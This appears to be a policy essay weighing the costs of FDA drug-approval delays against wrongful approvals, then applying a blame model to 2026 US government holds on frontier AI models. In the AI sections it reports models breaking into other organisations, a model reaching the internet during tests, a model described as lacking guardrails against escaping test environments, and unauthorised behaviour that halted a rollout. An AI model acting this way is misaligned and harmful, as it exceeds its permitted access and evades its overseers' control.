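Gieringer, a policy consultant at Stanford, wanted an estimate in lives instead of dollars. He looked at diseases for which the American death rate had fallen between 1950 and 1977 and asked medical experts how much of the fall was due to drugs. Most of the drugs' contribution came from blood-pressure drugs, which prevented strokes. He estimated that new drugs had lowered the annual death rate by 50 to 102 per 100,000 people over the 27 years, an average further drop of about two to four per 100,000 each year.

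If every drug had arrived a year late, the death rate would always have been a year behind. In a country of about 200 million people, that means 3,700 to 7,600 extra deaths a year, or 37,000 to 76,000 a decade. When Gieringer wrote, reports of the FDA's average review time for important drugs ranged from 8 to 19 months. He calculated that reviews of that length would cause between 21,000 and 120,000 deaths a decade.

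Like the misoprostol estimate, this calculation counts the whole review as delay. Comparing the United States with other countries gives a fairer measure of excessive delay. In 1980 Congress's General Accounting Office found that four of the five foreign countries it examined approved drugs 6 to 18 months faster than the United States. At Gieringer's rates, a lag of that length would have caused roughly 16,000 to 114,000 deaths a decade. Some drugs lagged further behind. The FDA approved propranolol, the first American beta-blocker, three years after Britain did. When Wardell surveyed doctors in both countries, the British thought the drugs unavailable in America were important, while most of the Americans had never heard of them.

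These comparisons describe the FDA of the 1960s and 1970s, before PDUFA set deadlines for its reviews. They also depend on the assumption that a delay in approval postpones all later benefits by the same amount. Gieringer notes that doctors neglected blood-pressure drugs for more than a decade after the first ones arrived, until a public campaign in the early 1970s. Drugs that the FDA had approved before 1962, when its reviews were short, saved most of the lives in his table.

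He compares the harm from delay with the harm from drug disasters that happened mostly in other countries. Thalidomide injured more than 10,000 babies worldwide, and he estimates that American approval would have added 10,000 to 19,000 casualties. A concentrated asthma inhaler containing isoproterenol killed about 3,500 children, mainly in Britain and Australia, and might have killed 8,000 Americans had it been approved in the United States. In Japan, clioquinol, a drug for diarrhoea, injured about 11,000 people, leaving many crippled or blind. All three disasters happened mainly in the 1960s, and their combined harm is about as large as the lower estimates of the harm from delay in a decade.

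However, a stricter review would probably not have prevented all of them. Isoproterenol and clioquinol were already on sale in the United States in other forms or for other uses, and the harm came from the way people used them. The Cato Institute (2024) notes that the FDA had not rejected even thalidomide when news of the birth defects arrived, and might well have approved it eventually. Gieringer reports that 13 of 22 later animal experiments failed to reveal the danger, including those on the most commonly used laboratory species.

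Americans were protected from thalidomide because its harms emerged in Europe while the FDA was still reviewing it. A country that approves drugs late learns from what happens to patients in countries that approve them early. This makes its caution look better in an international comparison than it would if every country did the same. If the whole world had waited as long as the FDA, more patients would have missed good drugs, and the first country to approve thalidomide would still have had a disaster.

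### What faster reviews were worth

PDUFA gave economists a better test because it changed the speed of reviews without changing the legal standard for approval. Tomas Philipson, a University of Chicago economist who had advised the FDA's commissioner, led the best-known attempt to work out whether the change was worthwhile. *Is the Food and Drug Administration Safe and Effective?* (Philipson and Sun, 2007) explains the method in plain language.

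They first estimated how much faster approvals had become. Approval times were falling by about 2% a year before 1992, by 9–10% a year under the new law, and by about 5% a year after Congress renewed it in 1997. The researchers then projected lifetime sales of $1,149 billion for 663 drugs on the American market between 1998 and 2002. They used these sales to estimate the companies' profits and the consumers' surplus, which grows when patents expire and prices fall. Finally, they calculated how much more these benefits would be worth if they arrived sooner. At a discount rate of 3% a year, $100 million of benefits is worth about $3 million more if it comes a year earlier.

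*Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2005) estimated the total gain at $18–31 billion, a small percentage of $1,149 billion but equivalent, by its estimate, to 180,000 to 310,000 years of life. The published version, *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008), lowered the bottom of the range to $14 billion and 140,000 life-years.

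These life-years match the dollar gains divided by $100,000, and nobody counted them by following patients. They therefore include the drug companies' extra profits, converted into life-years at the same rate. A cream that clears up a rash adds to the total in the same way as a drug that prevents strokes.

The researchers estimated the lives lost more directly. They looked up the deaths that doctors, patients and companies had reported to the FDA for drugs it approved under PDUFA and that later left the market. They multiplied those deaths by the years each victim could have expected to live, which gave about 56,000 life-years lost. They described this as an extreme upper bound because they blamed the drug for every reported death, assumed that none of the withdrawn drugs would have reached the market without PDUFA, and gave those drugs no credit for the patients they had helped. But they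 also left out nonfatal illnesses. Philipson and Sun concluded that before 1992 the FDA had probably provided too much safety at the expense of speed.

The comparison of 180,000 with 56,000 depends on the dollar value assigned to a life-year. Philipson and Sun considered anything from $100,000 to $300,000 reasonable. Since the gains are calculated from drug sales, a higher value increases the dollar losses but not the gains. At $300,000, the lost life-years would be worth about $16.6 billion, more than the lowest published estimate of the gains.

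The study also can't show which drugs the FDA should have reviewed faster. *The Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (2006), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, lists several limits that the researchers acknowledged. They combined all kinds of drugs, counted only U.S. sales, and did not separately examine the special procedures for urgent drugs. A large total gain could therefore include some classes of drugs that the FDA should have reviewed more slowly.

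### How Vioxx changes the total

The 56,000 life-years would be an upper bound only if the FDA had heard about nearly all the deaths. Its reporting system depends on someone suspecting that a drug caused the harm and choosing to report it. Reviews of such systems have found that for some kinds of drug about 94% of harmful reactions go unreported, and the FDA warns that its data can't show how often a reaction occurs.

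The harm from Vioxx, Merck's arthritis drug, was hard to notice because the drug caused heart attacks, which many of its older users might have had anyway. Philipson's team found reports of 1,349 deaths. David Graham, a drug-safety scientist at the FDA, and his colleagues instead studied patients of Kaiser Permanente, a Californian health plan, from 1999 to 2001. They compared the rate of heart attacks among people taking Vioxx with the rate among people taking other painkillers of the same family. Applying the difference to the number of Vioxx prescriptions nationwide, they estimated that the drug had caused 88,000 to 140,000 serious heart attacks. If 44% of these were fatal, as American figures suggested, Vioxx killed about 39,000 to 62,000 people.

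In 2024 a critic of the PDUFA study replaced the reported deaths in its calculation with these, and kept its assumption that each victim lost 16.2 years of life.

| | Deaths reported to the FDA | Graham's lower estimate | Graham's upper estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths from Vioxx | 1,349 | 38,720 | 61,600 |
| Life-years lost | about 22,000 | about 627,000 | about 998,000 |
| Cost at $100,000–300,000 per life-year, after discounting | – | $32–146 billion | $51–232 billion |

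The highest estimate of PDUFA's benefits from getting several hundred drugs to patients sooner is $31 billion. The deaths from one of those drugs turn that gain into a net loss of between $1 billion and $201 billion.

The critic's most favourable case was, if anything, too favourable to the law. Its loss of only $1 billion depends on discounting the lost years of life at 9% a year, although Philipson and Sun discounted the gains at 3%. If both were discounted at 3% and a life-year were valued at $100,000, the years of life lost under Graham's lower estimate would be worth about $49 billion, and PDUFA would show a net loss of at least $18 billion.

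But Graham's estimate is disputed. Sandra Kweder, another FDA official, said these were "not real deaths" but the product of a mathematical model with a number of assumptions. Her objection is partly unfair, since any estimate of unrecorded deaths has to come from a model. The trial that led Merck to withdraw the drug had also found a higher rate of heart attacks. Still, the total is much less certain than the danger. Doctors had chosen which patients got Vioxx, so those patients may have differed from the others in ways the researchers couldn't fully correct for. The other painkillers may have affected the heart too. And Graham's team had to assume that Californian members of one health plan resembled Vioxx users elsewhere.

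The bigger problem is deciding how much of the harm to blame on faster reviews. The critic concedes that the FDA might have approved Vioxx without PDUFA. Carpenter's team listed it among the drugs approved just before a deadline, so haste is a plausible cause, but nobody knows whether a few more months would have exposed the danger. Suppose there was a one-in-three chance that a slower review would have kept Vioxx off the market. Faster reviews would then be responsible for a third of the $49 billion, or about $16 billion. Leaving aside the other withdrawn drugs, the effect of PDUFA would be between a loss of $2 billion and a gain of $15 billion. With Graham's upper estimate and a higher dollar value for each life-year, it would be a large loss again.

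This sensitivity is a general problem with judging a certifier by its record. Suppose faster approval brings benefits of $3 billion a year but carries a 3% chance each year of letting through a drug that does $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is also $3 billion a year, so on average the policy has no net benefit. Yet a seven-year study has an 81% chance of containing no disaster and showing a gain of $21 billion. If it includes exactly one disaster, it will show a loss of $79 billion. Both results are wrong about the policy, and better data about those seven years would not correct either of them. Only a much longer record, or an independent estimate of how often disasters happen, would help.

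Peltzman's study had the same weakness in its estimate of the cost of another thalidomide. This weakness is also a reason to doubt the confident totals on the other side. An estimate based on one terrible drug can't show that faster approval will usually do more harm than good, and a few years without a disaster can't show that it is safe.

### A different standard for each disease

Montazerhodjat and Lo avoid this problem by asking how strict the FDA should be in a single trial, given what the patients stand to lose, rather than judging the agency's whole record. They estimate that the optimal chance of approving an ineffective drug ranges from 27.9% for pancreatic cancer to 1.1% for chronic kidney disease, compared with the conventional 2.5%.

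In one model of a drug trial, half the participants get the new drug and the rest get a placebo or the existing treatment. The drug either works, with an effect of fixed size, or is useless and has side effects. Before the trial, the two possibilities are equally likely. The designer chooses how many people to enrol and how good the results must be for the drug to pass.

Next they assign a number to the harm from each outcome. For the side effects of a useless drug, they use the average harm from medical treatment in the United States, which is 0.07 on a scale where 0 is full health and 1 is death. For rejecting a good drug, they use the severity of the disease. To calculate severity, they add the number of people the disease kills in a year to the years that others spend disabled by it, with each year weighted by how bad the disability is. They then divide by the number of people who have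 the disease or died of it. Pancreatic cancer scores 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05.

The trial itself also has costs. If the drug is useless, everyone who takes it in the trial suffers its side effects. If it works, every extra participant makes the trial longer and keeps all the other patients waiting. Montazerhodjat and Lo assume that enrolling 1,000 people in each half of the trial forfeits 4% of the benefit of a good drug. Let *N* be the number of patients with the disease, *n* the number in each half of the trial, *c*₁ the harm from side effects and *c*₂ the severity of the disease. Let α be the chance that a useless drug passes and β the chance that a good drug fails. The expected cost is then

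½(α*Nc*₁ + *nc*₁) + ½(β*Nc*₂ + 0.00004*nNc*₂).

The first bracket is the cost if the drug is useless, and the second is the cost if it works. The best trial minimizes their sum. A stricter pass mark lowers α but raises β, while a larger trial lowers both but takes longer.

The ratio *c*₁/*c*₂ is the harm ratio for a drug of this kind, so the results can be used directly in the formula for the approval threshold. The last two columns below are calculated from the severities, which are rounded.

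| Disease | Severity | Best chance of passing a useless drug | Harm ratio | Approval threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 0.1 | 91% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 0.14 | 88% |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% | 0.6 | 63% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 1.4 | 42% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 1.4 | 42% |

A regulator should approve a drug for pancreatic cancer even if the trial leaves a 90% chance that it is useless, because the few patients it might save have much to gain and the others lose little by trying it. But the regulator should refuse a diabetes drug that has about a 50% chance of being useless.

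The conventional 2.5% standard is stricter than the best figure for 20 of the 25 diseases Montazerhodjat and Lo studied. But the five diseases for which it is too loose include diabetes and chronic lung disease, which are very common, and together the five account for about three-quarters of all the cases in the data. The standard is therefore slightly too loose for most patients, so the finding supports the FDA's critics less strongly than the count of diseases suggests. Montazerhodjat and Lo also worked backwards to find a disease for which a conventional trial would be ideal, and got a mild one with fewer than 25,000 sufferers.

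For many years the FDA generally wanted two successful trials. A useless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing one such trial and about a 0.06% chance of passing both. The second figure is far below the model's optimal figure for any of the 25 diseases, so on this model the old practice was too strict for all of them. The agency's move to a single trial as its default, reported in 2026, is an improvement for most, but a more exact reform would require more evidence for diabetes drugs than for pancreatic cancer drugs.

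These percentages are less exact than they look. The version that Montazerhodjat and Lo published with Leah Isakov in 2019 gives ranges of 23.9–27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2–1.5% for prostate cancer. Assigning a harm of 0.07 to every drug's side effects is a bigger simplification. Some cancer drugs are far more toxic than that, and a regulator should demand better evidence for them. The severity score for each disease is also an average. Many men live for years with prostate cancer that hardly affects them, and including them lowers the score for men whose cancer has spread, who may be about as badly off as someone with pancreatic cancer.

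The model also leaves out drugs like Vioxx, which relieved pain but sometimes killed. In the model, bad drugs are useless and have ordinary side effects, so a regulator who relied on it would still need another way to guard against a rare disaster. Larger or longer trials help, which is one reason to keep asking for more evidence than the table suggests for a drug meant for millions of people.

### Generic drugs and Covid-19 vaccines

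The FDA's treatment of generic drugs is easier to judge. A generic is a copy of a medicine whose patent has expired, so doctors already have years of experience with the original. The agency still has to check that the copy is properly made, but it has little to learn about whether the medicine works. In 2015, according to Mulligan, thousands of applications were waiting and the median approval took 42 months. The law required the FDA to decide within 180 days. In about a quarter of markets, only one company had approval to sell a generic.

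Patients paid higher prices because of these delays. The FDA found that a generic cost 6% less than the branded drug when one company sold it, 48% less with two companies and 56% less with three. After the agency began prioritising drugs with little competition in 2017, approvals rose from 54 a month to 73. Another team estimated that the generics approved in 2017 would save $16 billion a year. Prescription prices had been rising faster than inflation but then fell behind it, though Mulligan notes that changes in Medicaid, the public insurance programme for low-income people, may explain part of this. Cheaper generics reduce the reward for inventing new drugs, but he calculates that the benefit to patients was larger.

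The median wait for approval of a generic drug grew from 32 to 42 months in the first three years after Congress let the FDA charge generic companies fees. Such a long wait for a copy of a familiar drug is hard to defend on safety grounds. The theory that officials delay approvals out of fear doesn't explain it especially well either, and the agency blamed a shortage of reviewers.

Mulligan also argues that the quick approval of Covid-19 vaccines in 2020 had "unprecedented net benefits", because it protected the economy as well as people's health. He adds a harm from delay that the earlier studies missed. Some people waiting for a vaccine take remedies that the FDA doesn't regulate and that may be useless or dangerous, so holding back a tested product can increase the use of untested ones.

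The vaccines were unusual, however. The disease was spreading so fast that large trials could produce clear results in months, so the FDA gave up less information than it would have by rushing an arthritis drug. Each week of delay also did far more harm than usual. In the model, *p* was low and the harm ratio was small, and both favoured approval. In 1976, by contrast, the expected swine flu epidemic never came, so the vaccine caused a few cases of paralysis for almost no benefit.

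Whether fast drug approval looks beneficial or reckless depends on which drugs a study includes, because the Covid-19 vaccines show the benefits of speed and Vioxx shows the dangers. The record therefore does not support a single verdict on whether the FDA has been too cautious, but it does support some narrower ones. The agency was too slow with generics, and probably with heart drugs around 1970. Its usual standard of proof has been too strict for fatal diseases that have no good treatment. The case for more caution is strongest for drugs like Vioxx, which millions of people took for a condition that seldom kills and for which other painkillers were already on sale.

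## Who was blamed when AI models were held back in 2026

In 2026 the United States government began to delay AI models, although Congress had not created a body to certify them. The president, his advisers and several agencies argued over each case. Their decisions are the first real evidence on whether people notice when officials hold back a frontier model, and whom they blame.

### The order Trump postponed

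President Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI and cybersecurity on 21 May, and the White House had told executives from the leading AI companies to attend. He postponed the signing that day, telling reporters that the order "could have been a blocker" and that he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) points out that a leaked draft was much milder than his description. It would have given the government access to the most capable models for 90 days before launch, but only if the developers agreed, and one clause ruled out any licensing scheme.

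According to press reports that Görgen cites, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk and David Sacks each spoke to Trump in the hours before he changed his mind. Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been the president's AI adviser until March, had told a senior official he feared the voluntary reviews might one day become mandatory.

In the earlier model, *W* is the penalty for withholding any product, good or bad. Trump faced it before anyone had withheld a product or any company had lost sales because of the new review. Postponing the order did him little political harm. He overruled the officials who had negotiated it, including his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Görgen criticised him in Tech Policy Press, mainly for returning the subject to private bargaining in which AI companies would be "the only external voices in the room."

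### A review of up to 30 days

The companies' victory lasted twelve days, until Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The order told the national security agencies to build a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The agencies also had to design a process for developers to ask whether an unreleased model was capable enough to qualify for review, according to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*. The government could then spend up to 30 days on the review, according to *License to Model* (2026), a guide to the new rules by the law firm HSF Kramer. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* singles out Section 3(c), which again ruled out mandatory licensing.

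Pressure from the companies did not prevent the review. It may have shortened it from 90 days to 30, but nobody has shown that the phone calls caused the change. Some officials were more worried about letting a dangerous model through, especially after Anthropic developed Mythos, which could carry out cyberattacks. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* described the order as a win for Bessent and for Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, who both wanted to give security more weight.

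In theory, the officials had good reason to be quick and lenient, because a developer tired of waiting could release its model anyway. Within two weeks, the administration showed that it had other ways to stop a release.

### The Fable 5 shutdown

Claude Fable 5 was the public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the second week of June, the administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using either model. According to the Cato Institute, Anthropic found the ban so complex to enforce that it had to shut both models down. The shutdown lasted 18 or 19 days by different counts, possibly because only some include both the first and last day.

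The Commerce Department formally made the decision. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes it as the outcome of a contest among Sacks, Wiles, Bessent and several business leaders for influence over the president. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, apparently played a smaller part. The government's testing centre seems to have examined the model only days earlier, but its findings had little effect.

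Anthropic and the businesses around the world that relied on its models were the losers. They knew what they were missing because they had been using it the week before, whereas heart patients in the 1970s had needed a pharmacologist to tell them. Complaints came quickly from different political directions. The Brennan Center (2026), a liberal legal institute, called the ban "chaotic" on 16 June. Ten days later, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the voluntary programme had become a system of "de facto involuntary licensing". Cato, which dislikes the FDA's approval process, thought this one was in some ways worse. The FDA at least has to decide on technical grounds, but nobody knew what had made Fable too dangerous to sell or what would make it safe enough.

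It is much harder to say whether the delay was wrongful. Another private organisation had claimed that users could get round Fable's safeguards. Anthropic said it had tested the model with government officials, who assured it the model was safe. According to Cato, the government then justified the ban with verbal evidence and no report of an expert evaluation. Fable came back with new guardrails that limit what it can do and switch users to weaker models more often. The delay may have made Fable safer if the weakness in its safeguards was serious, but otherwise customers waited nearly three weeks for a worse product.

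The administration lifted the controls after private talks with Anthropic. Cato blamed "the White House" and asked Congress to write proper rules, but did not call for anyone to be fired. When so many people take part in a decision, each can expect to escape most of the blame.

Sharing blame doesn't by itself make officials more cautious or more lax. Suppose *n* officials decide together and divide every punishment equally. Each then prefers approval when

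*pF*/*n* < (1 − *p*)*D*/*n* + *W*/*n*.

The *n* cancels, so the approval threshold stays the same. Now suppose each official also has a private reason to refuse, such as a grudge against the company, which is worth *g* to him however many others take part. He prefers approval when

*p* < (*D* + *W* − *ng*) / (*F* + *D*).

The more widely officials share the blame, the more their other motives matter. With *F* at 9, *D* at 1 and *W* at 4, the threshold without a grudge is 50%. A grudge worth 0.5 lowers it to 45% if one official takes all the blame, but to 25% if five officials share it. A wish to favour a friendly company would raise the threshold in the same way.

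The administration was feuding with Anthropic at the time, and the Pentagon had designated the company a "supply chain risk". A grudge could therefore have influenced the Fable decision, but there is no proof that it did.

### GPT-5.6 and its approved customers

On 24 June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government wanted GPT-5.6 to go first to a short list of trusted partners, and that officials would be "approving access customer by customer" during this period. Stan (2026) reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that the request came out of conversations with Cairncross's office and the White House's science office. It was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

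A staged release, like the FDA's accelerated approval, gives some customers the product early, which changes who complains. A bank without access has a stronger grievance if a competitor is already using the new model than if nobody has it, and the competitor has a reason to keep quiet.

OpenAI confirmed the arrangement on 26 June. Four days later, Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that limits on the release and export of American models could slow innovation and help Chinese rivals win, both in developing models and in selling them abroad. That complaint adds to *W* because it applies whether or not the model is dangerous. Critics had already made the same argument about China against the May order.

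The officials eventually approved a wider release. The main consequence for them was criticism of the administration's inconsistency. Axios' *AI+ Government* described a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions by a government that claimed to oppose regulating AI. Like Cato's complaint about Fable, this criticism targeted the administration as a whole.

### The secret framework

The executive order gave officials until 1 August to finish the rules for reviewing models. They met the deadline, but the White House would not disclose what was in the framework, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Sources gave Axios some details, which The Blaze repeated in *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026). The framework covered closed-source models that might threaten national security and exempted open-source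 ones. It also limited how far a company's own employees could use a new model during the 30-day review, so officials would delay some internal use as well as sales.

The Blaze, a conservative outlet, complained that the review would give China time to steal from American companies and perhaps overtake them. Most critics objected to the secrecy. In September, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted the White House to publish the framework. The large companies had read it, while open-source developers had largely missed the preview. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* called the framework "voluntary" in name only. In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking which models it covered, in Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions*.

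Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. The government released 132 pages in September, but they revealed very little, according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the administration later refused to hand over key documents despite an agreement with the group.

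Semafor's *View* partly defended the White House. It accepted that secret tests for drugs or cars would not inspire confidence, but argued that the government did not yet have much of a method to hide. It said the real purpose of the tests was to give officials an early look at what was coming, and that they had good reason to keep private the findings that would be useful in cyberattack and defence. Homeland Security Newswire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* replied that officials could withhold the dangerous details and still publish their criteria and the definition of a covered model.

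Secret criteria protect officials from blame for both errors, because outsiders cannot show that a model that later does damage failed the officials' own test, or that a good model they held back passed it. But the developer of a delayed model knows it is waiting and can complain. Secrecy should therefore lower the expected punishment for wrongful approval more than for wrongful delay, which pushes officials towards approval. It also leads people to suspect favouritism when a model passes and political revenge when one fails, but this distrust falls on the whole government, so individual reviewers have little to fear from it.

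### The testing centre loses its directors

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that tests models before release, was the closest thing the United States had to an AI certifier. It has since become CAISSI, the body Amodei would give power over pauses. In 2026 developers did not have to follow its recommendations.

In April, Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, lost the job of running it within days. Transformer says the White House removed him four days into his tenure, and Hindustan Times reports that the White House abruptly asked him to resign. In *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), the Commerce Department tells the Daily Signal that it decided against appointing Burns while he was still going through the hiring formalities, and chose Chris Fall instead. The accounts therefore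 differ on whether Burns had formally started the job.

The department did not explain its reversal further. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House acted after realising that Burns had worked for Anthropic. Some officials told reporters they thought the feud with the company was the reason. Neither explanation involves Burns wrongly approving or delaying a model, and he had hardly had time to do either.

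Fall left the job in July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he had resigned and that the head of CAISI's parent institute would run CAISI temporarily. In August, Democratic congressman Ro Khanna cited public reports that the White House had forced out both men. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the* (2026) reported that the centre still had no permanent leader in November.

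In June the centre also stopped publishing its assessments of AI models. According to Hindustan Times, Cairncross and other officials told it to stop while they put the executive order into effect. Some of their colleagues suspected that Cairncross and his allies wanted more control over the testing. The centre kept evaluating models in private but had not resumed publication by November. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

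Frances Kelsey got her medal because the public could see that her doubts about thalidomide had been right. A CAISI scientist who correctly warns against a model in an unpublished report can't expect similar credit. Keeping reports unpublished therefore lowers *R*, the reward for refusing a harmful product, and makes approval slightly more attractive. Britain's AI Security Institute gives its staff a better chance of recognition. According to Transformer, OpenAI and Anthropic both list vulnerabilities that the institute found in their recent models, but none that CAISI found. The institute also has almost six times CAISI's funding, so publicity explains only part of the difference.

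As CAISI declined, OpenAI and other developers told officials that it was important to preserve the centre's power. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, also supported the centre and wanted it to publish more high-quality research (Budd, 2026, *CAISI Letter*). The companies' support doesn't fit the prediction that companies will always oppose a reviewer. OpenAI may have preferred familiar technical testers to security officials, who might have been more willing to delay its models.

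Henry Miller said that approving a bad drug could end an FDA official's career. Burns's career at CAISI ended because of politics before he could wrongly approve or delay a model. But this shows only how one administration treated a weak office over a few months. A director who had legal power to block models, and whom Congress protected from dismissal, would have less reason to fear the White House and more reason to fear hearings.

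### Who was blamed for the summer's attacks

Several developers admitted between July and September that their models had broken into other organisations. In KTVU's list of incidents, the blame falls on the companies rather than on whoever had let the models through. Meta passed some of the blame to a contractor, the security start-up Irregular, saying that a "misconfiguration" during Irregular's tests had let Meta's Muse model reach the internet.

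Officials had an easy defence because nobody had asked them to approve the tests in which most of these attacks happened, and Google's took place before Trump had signed the order that created the review. The incidents are therefore weak evidence of how much blame an official would face for approving a model that later did harm.

Khanna came closer to blaming officials for being too lax. In *Khanna Letter to Commerce on CAISI*, dated 13 August, Khanna (2026) criticised the Commerce Department for leaving CAISI without a permanent director and refusing to publish findings on Chinese models. He quoted a researcher's warning that one of these models, Kimi K3, would pursue a goal "by any means necessary" and lacked guardrails to stop it from escaping a test environment. But the American review covered only models from American developers, so Khanna was accusing the department of failing to monitor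 a danger rather than of approving a dangerous model.

Fable may be the best example of a possible wrongful approval. If officials assured Anthropic that the model was safe, and it was too dangerous to leave on sale, they made a serious mistake. Anthropic and its customers took the punishment. Officials may have suffered in private, since quarrels inside a government often go unreported, but they did not take the public blame. The 737 MAX crashes had a similar result, and Boeing suffered far more than any FAA official.

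Politicians had more to fear from voters. Johnson writes that a broad backlash against AI, data centres and Silicon Valley's influence on policy helped define the November midterm elections. That could make members of Congress more willing to punish laxity in future. However, people who vote against a candidate because of a nearby data centre aren't blaming a reviewer for approving a dangerous model.

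### Delays the developers chose

Developers also held back models voluntarily in the autumn. OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September after its researchers raised safety concerns. According to KTVU, the company said it had to balance the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI itself lost sales by waiting, so it had good reason to notice the cost. Its choice suggests that it thought the model was risky, or that after the summer's attacks it expected heavy blame if another of its models misbehaved.

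On 30 November, Anthropic announced a six-week delay to training its next model. It also said it had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the software that detects misuse, and had limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work and had fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Amodei was therefore using the time to reduce the risk, which is what he thinks a regulator's delays should do.

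Some people praised parts of the announcement, and others thought Anthropic was still going too fast. Zvi called its commitment to admit outside evaluators "excellent" but doubted that Anthropic's idea of safety was close to good enough. Within hours, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans an AI system could become, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

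Anthropic had also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares this to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when he ought to stop. Häggström was criticising Anthropic for not being nearly cautious enough, before the model existed, whereas a regulator who delays a model is usually criticised for being too cautious.

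Other critics thought the delay served Anthropic's own interests. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company had seen the original November date or would be able to check when training began. The company had released new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading, so the delay did not affect what it was selling that quarter. The essay accepts that Anthropic probably postponed something, because a false statement to investors would be legally risky. Freedom Bunker records a different reaction, that Anthropic was calling for restraint while Google carried on. Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October.

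The rise in Anthropic's shares that day is poor evidence that investors approved. EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI’s Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026) reported that the shares had risen about 11% the previous Friday and more than 3% before Monday's opening. MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, was about to add Anthropic to its indexes, and this would force many funds to buy the shares at Monday's close. *Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100* (2026) says the price swung between about $74 and $123 in little more than a week.

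Investors also knew about the delay before they bought, because Anthropic's prospectus, filed on 26 October, listed among its risks that the company had postponed training a new model by more than a month. The price on the first day of trading should already have reflected most of this, so the jump on 30 November could at most show what investors thought of the extra detail and of Amodei's proposals for new laws.

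Anthropic's training delay lasted more than twice as long as the Fable shutdown, but critics of the delay mostly called it too short or insincere, while critics of the shutdown wanted the product back. The complaints differed partly because officials imposed the shutdown, whereas Anthropic chose to delay training. Fable's customers also knew exactly what they had lost, but nobody had used the model that Anthropic had not yet trained.

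That difference makes the outcry over Fable and GPT-5.6 a poor guide to delays in general. Customers were already using Fable, and OpenAI was about to launch GPT-5.6. The outcry is no evidence of the losses that worried Peltzman, such as a model that a small company decided not to build after seeing what happened to Fable.

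## Whether catastrophic stakes reverse the bias

Officials who review later models may have to weigh complaints like those of Fable's customers against catastrophic stakes, meaning a possible harm so large, up to human extinction, that nobody could repair or compensate for it. Two claims are easy to confuse here. One is that a certifier who is too cautious with drugs would be right to be just as cautious with AI. The other is that the certifier would not be cautious enough with AI. Both can be true of the same official, because higher stakes lower the threshold best for society but may barely change the threshold that fear of blame produces.

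### Why more caution may be right

The best approval threshold falls as the harm ratio rises. The official described earlier, whose blame ratio is 9, approves anything with less than a 10% chance of harm. He is too cautious if the two errors do equal harm, but at a harm ratio of 99 he should approve only what has less than a 1% chance of harm. Anyone who applies the economists' complaint about drugs to AI therefore has to show that the harm ratio stays low.

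A high harm ratio doesn't justify refusing everything. *Addressing Catastrophic Risks* argues that eliminating catastrophes is impossible and often a mistake to attempt, and that the aim should be to reduce the risks to efficient levels. Even at a harm ratio of 999, a certifier should approve a model with a one-in-2,000 chance of catastrophe.

### The ceiling on punishment

Society's loss from a wrongful approval can grow almost without limit, but the official responsible can lose only his job, his reputation and perhaps his freedom. If approving a product that kills a thousand people already ruins him, his penalty for approving one that kills a million can't be a thousand times greater.

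If the harm ratio is 999 and the blame ratio is still 9, the best threshold for approval is a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, but the official approves at up to 10%, which is a hundred times too high. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured either ratio for AI. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of catastrophe, and a wrongful delay counts as one unit of harm to society and one unit of blame for the official. The expected harm to society is 0.05 × 999, or about 50 units, if he approves the model and 0.95 if he refuses. His expected blame is only 0.05 × 9, or 0.45 units, if he approves and 0.95 if he refuses, so he approves, even though the same blame ratio made him too cautious with an ordinary drug.

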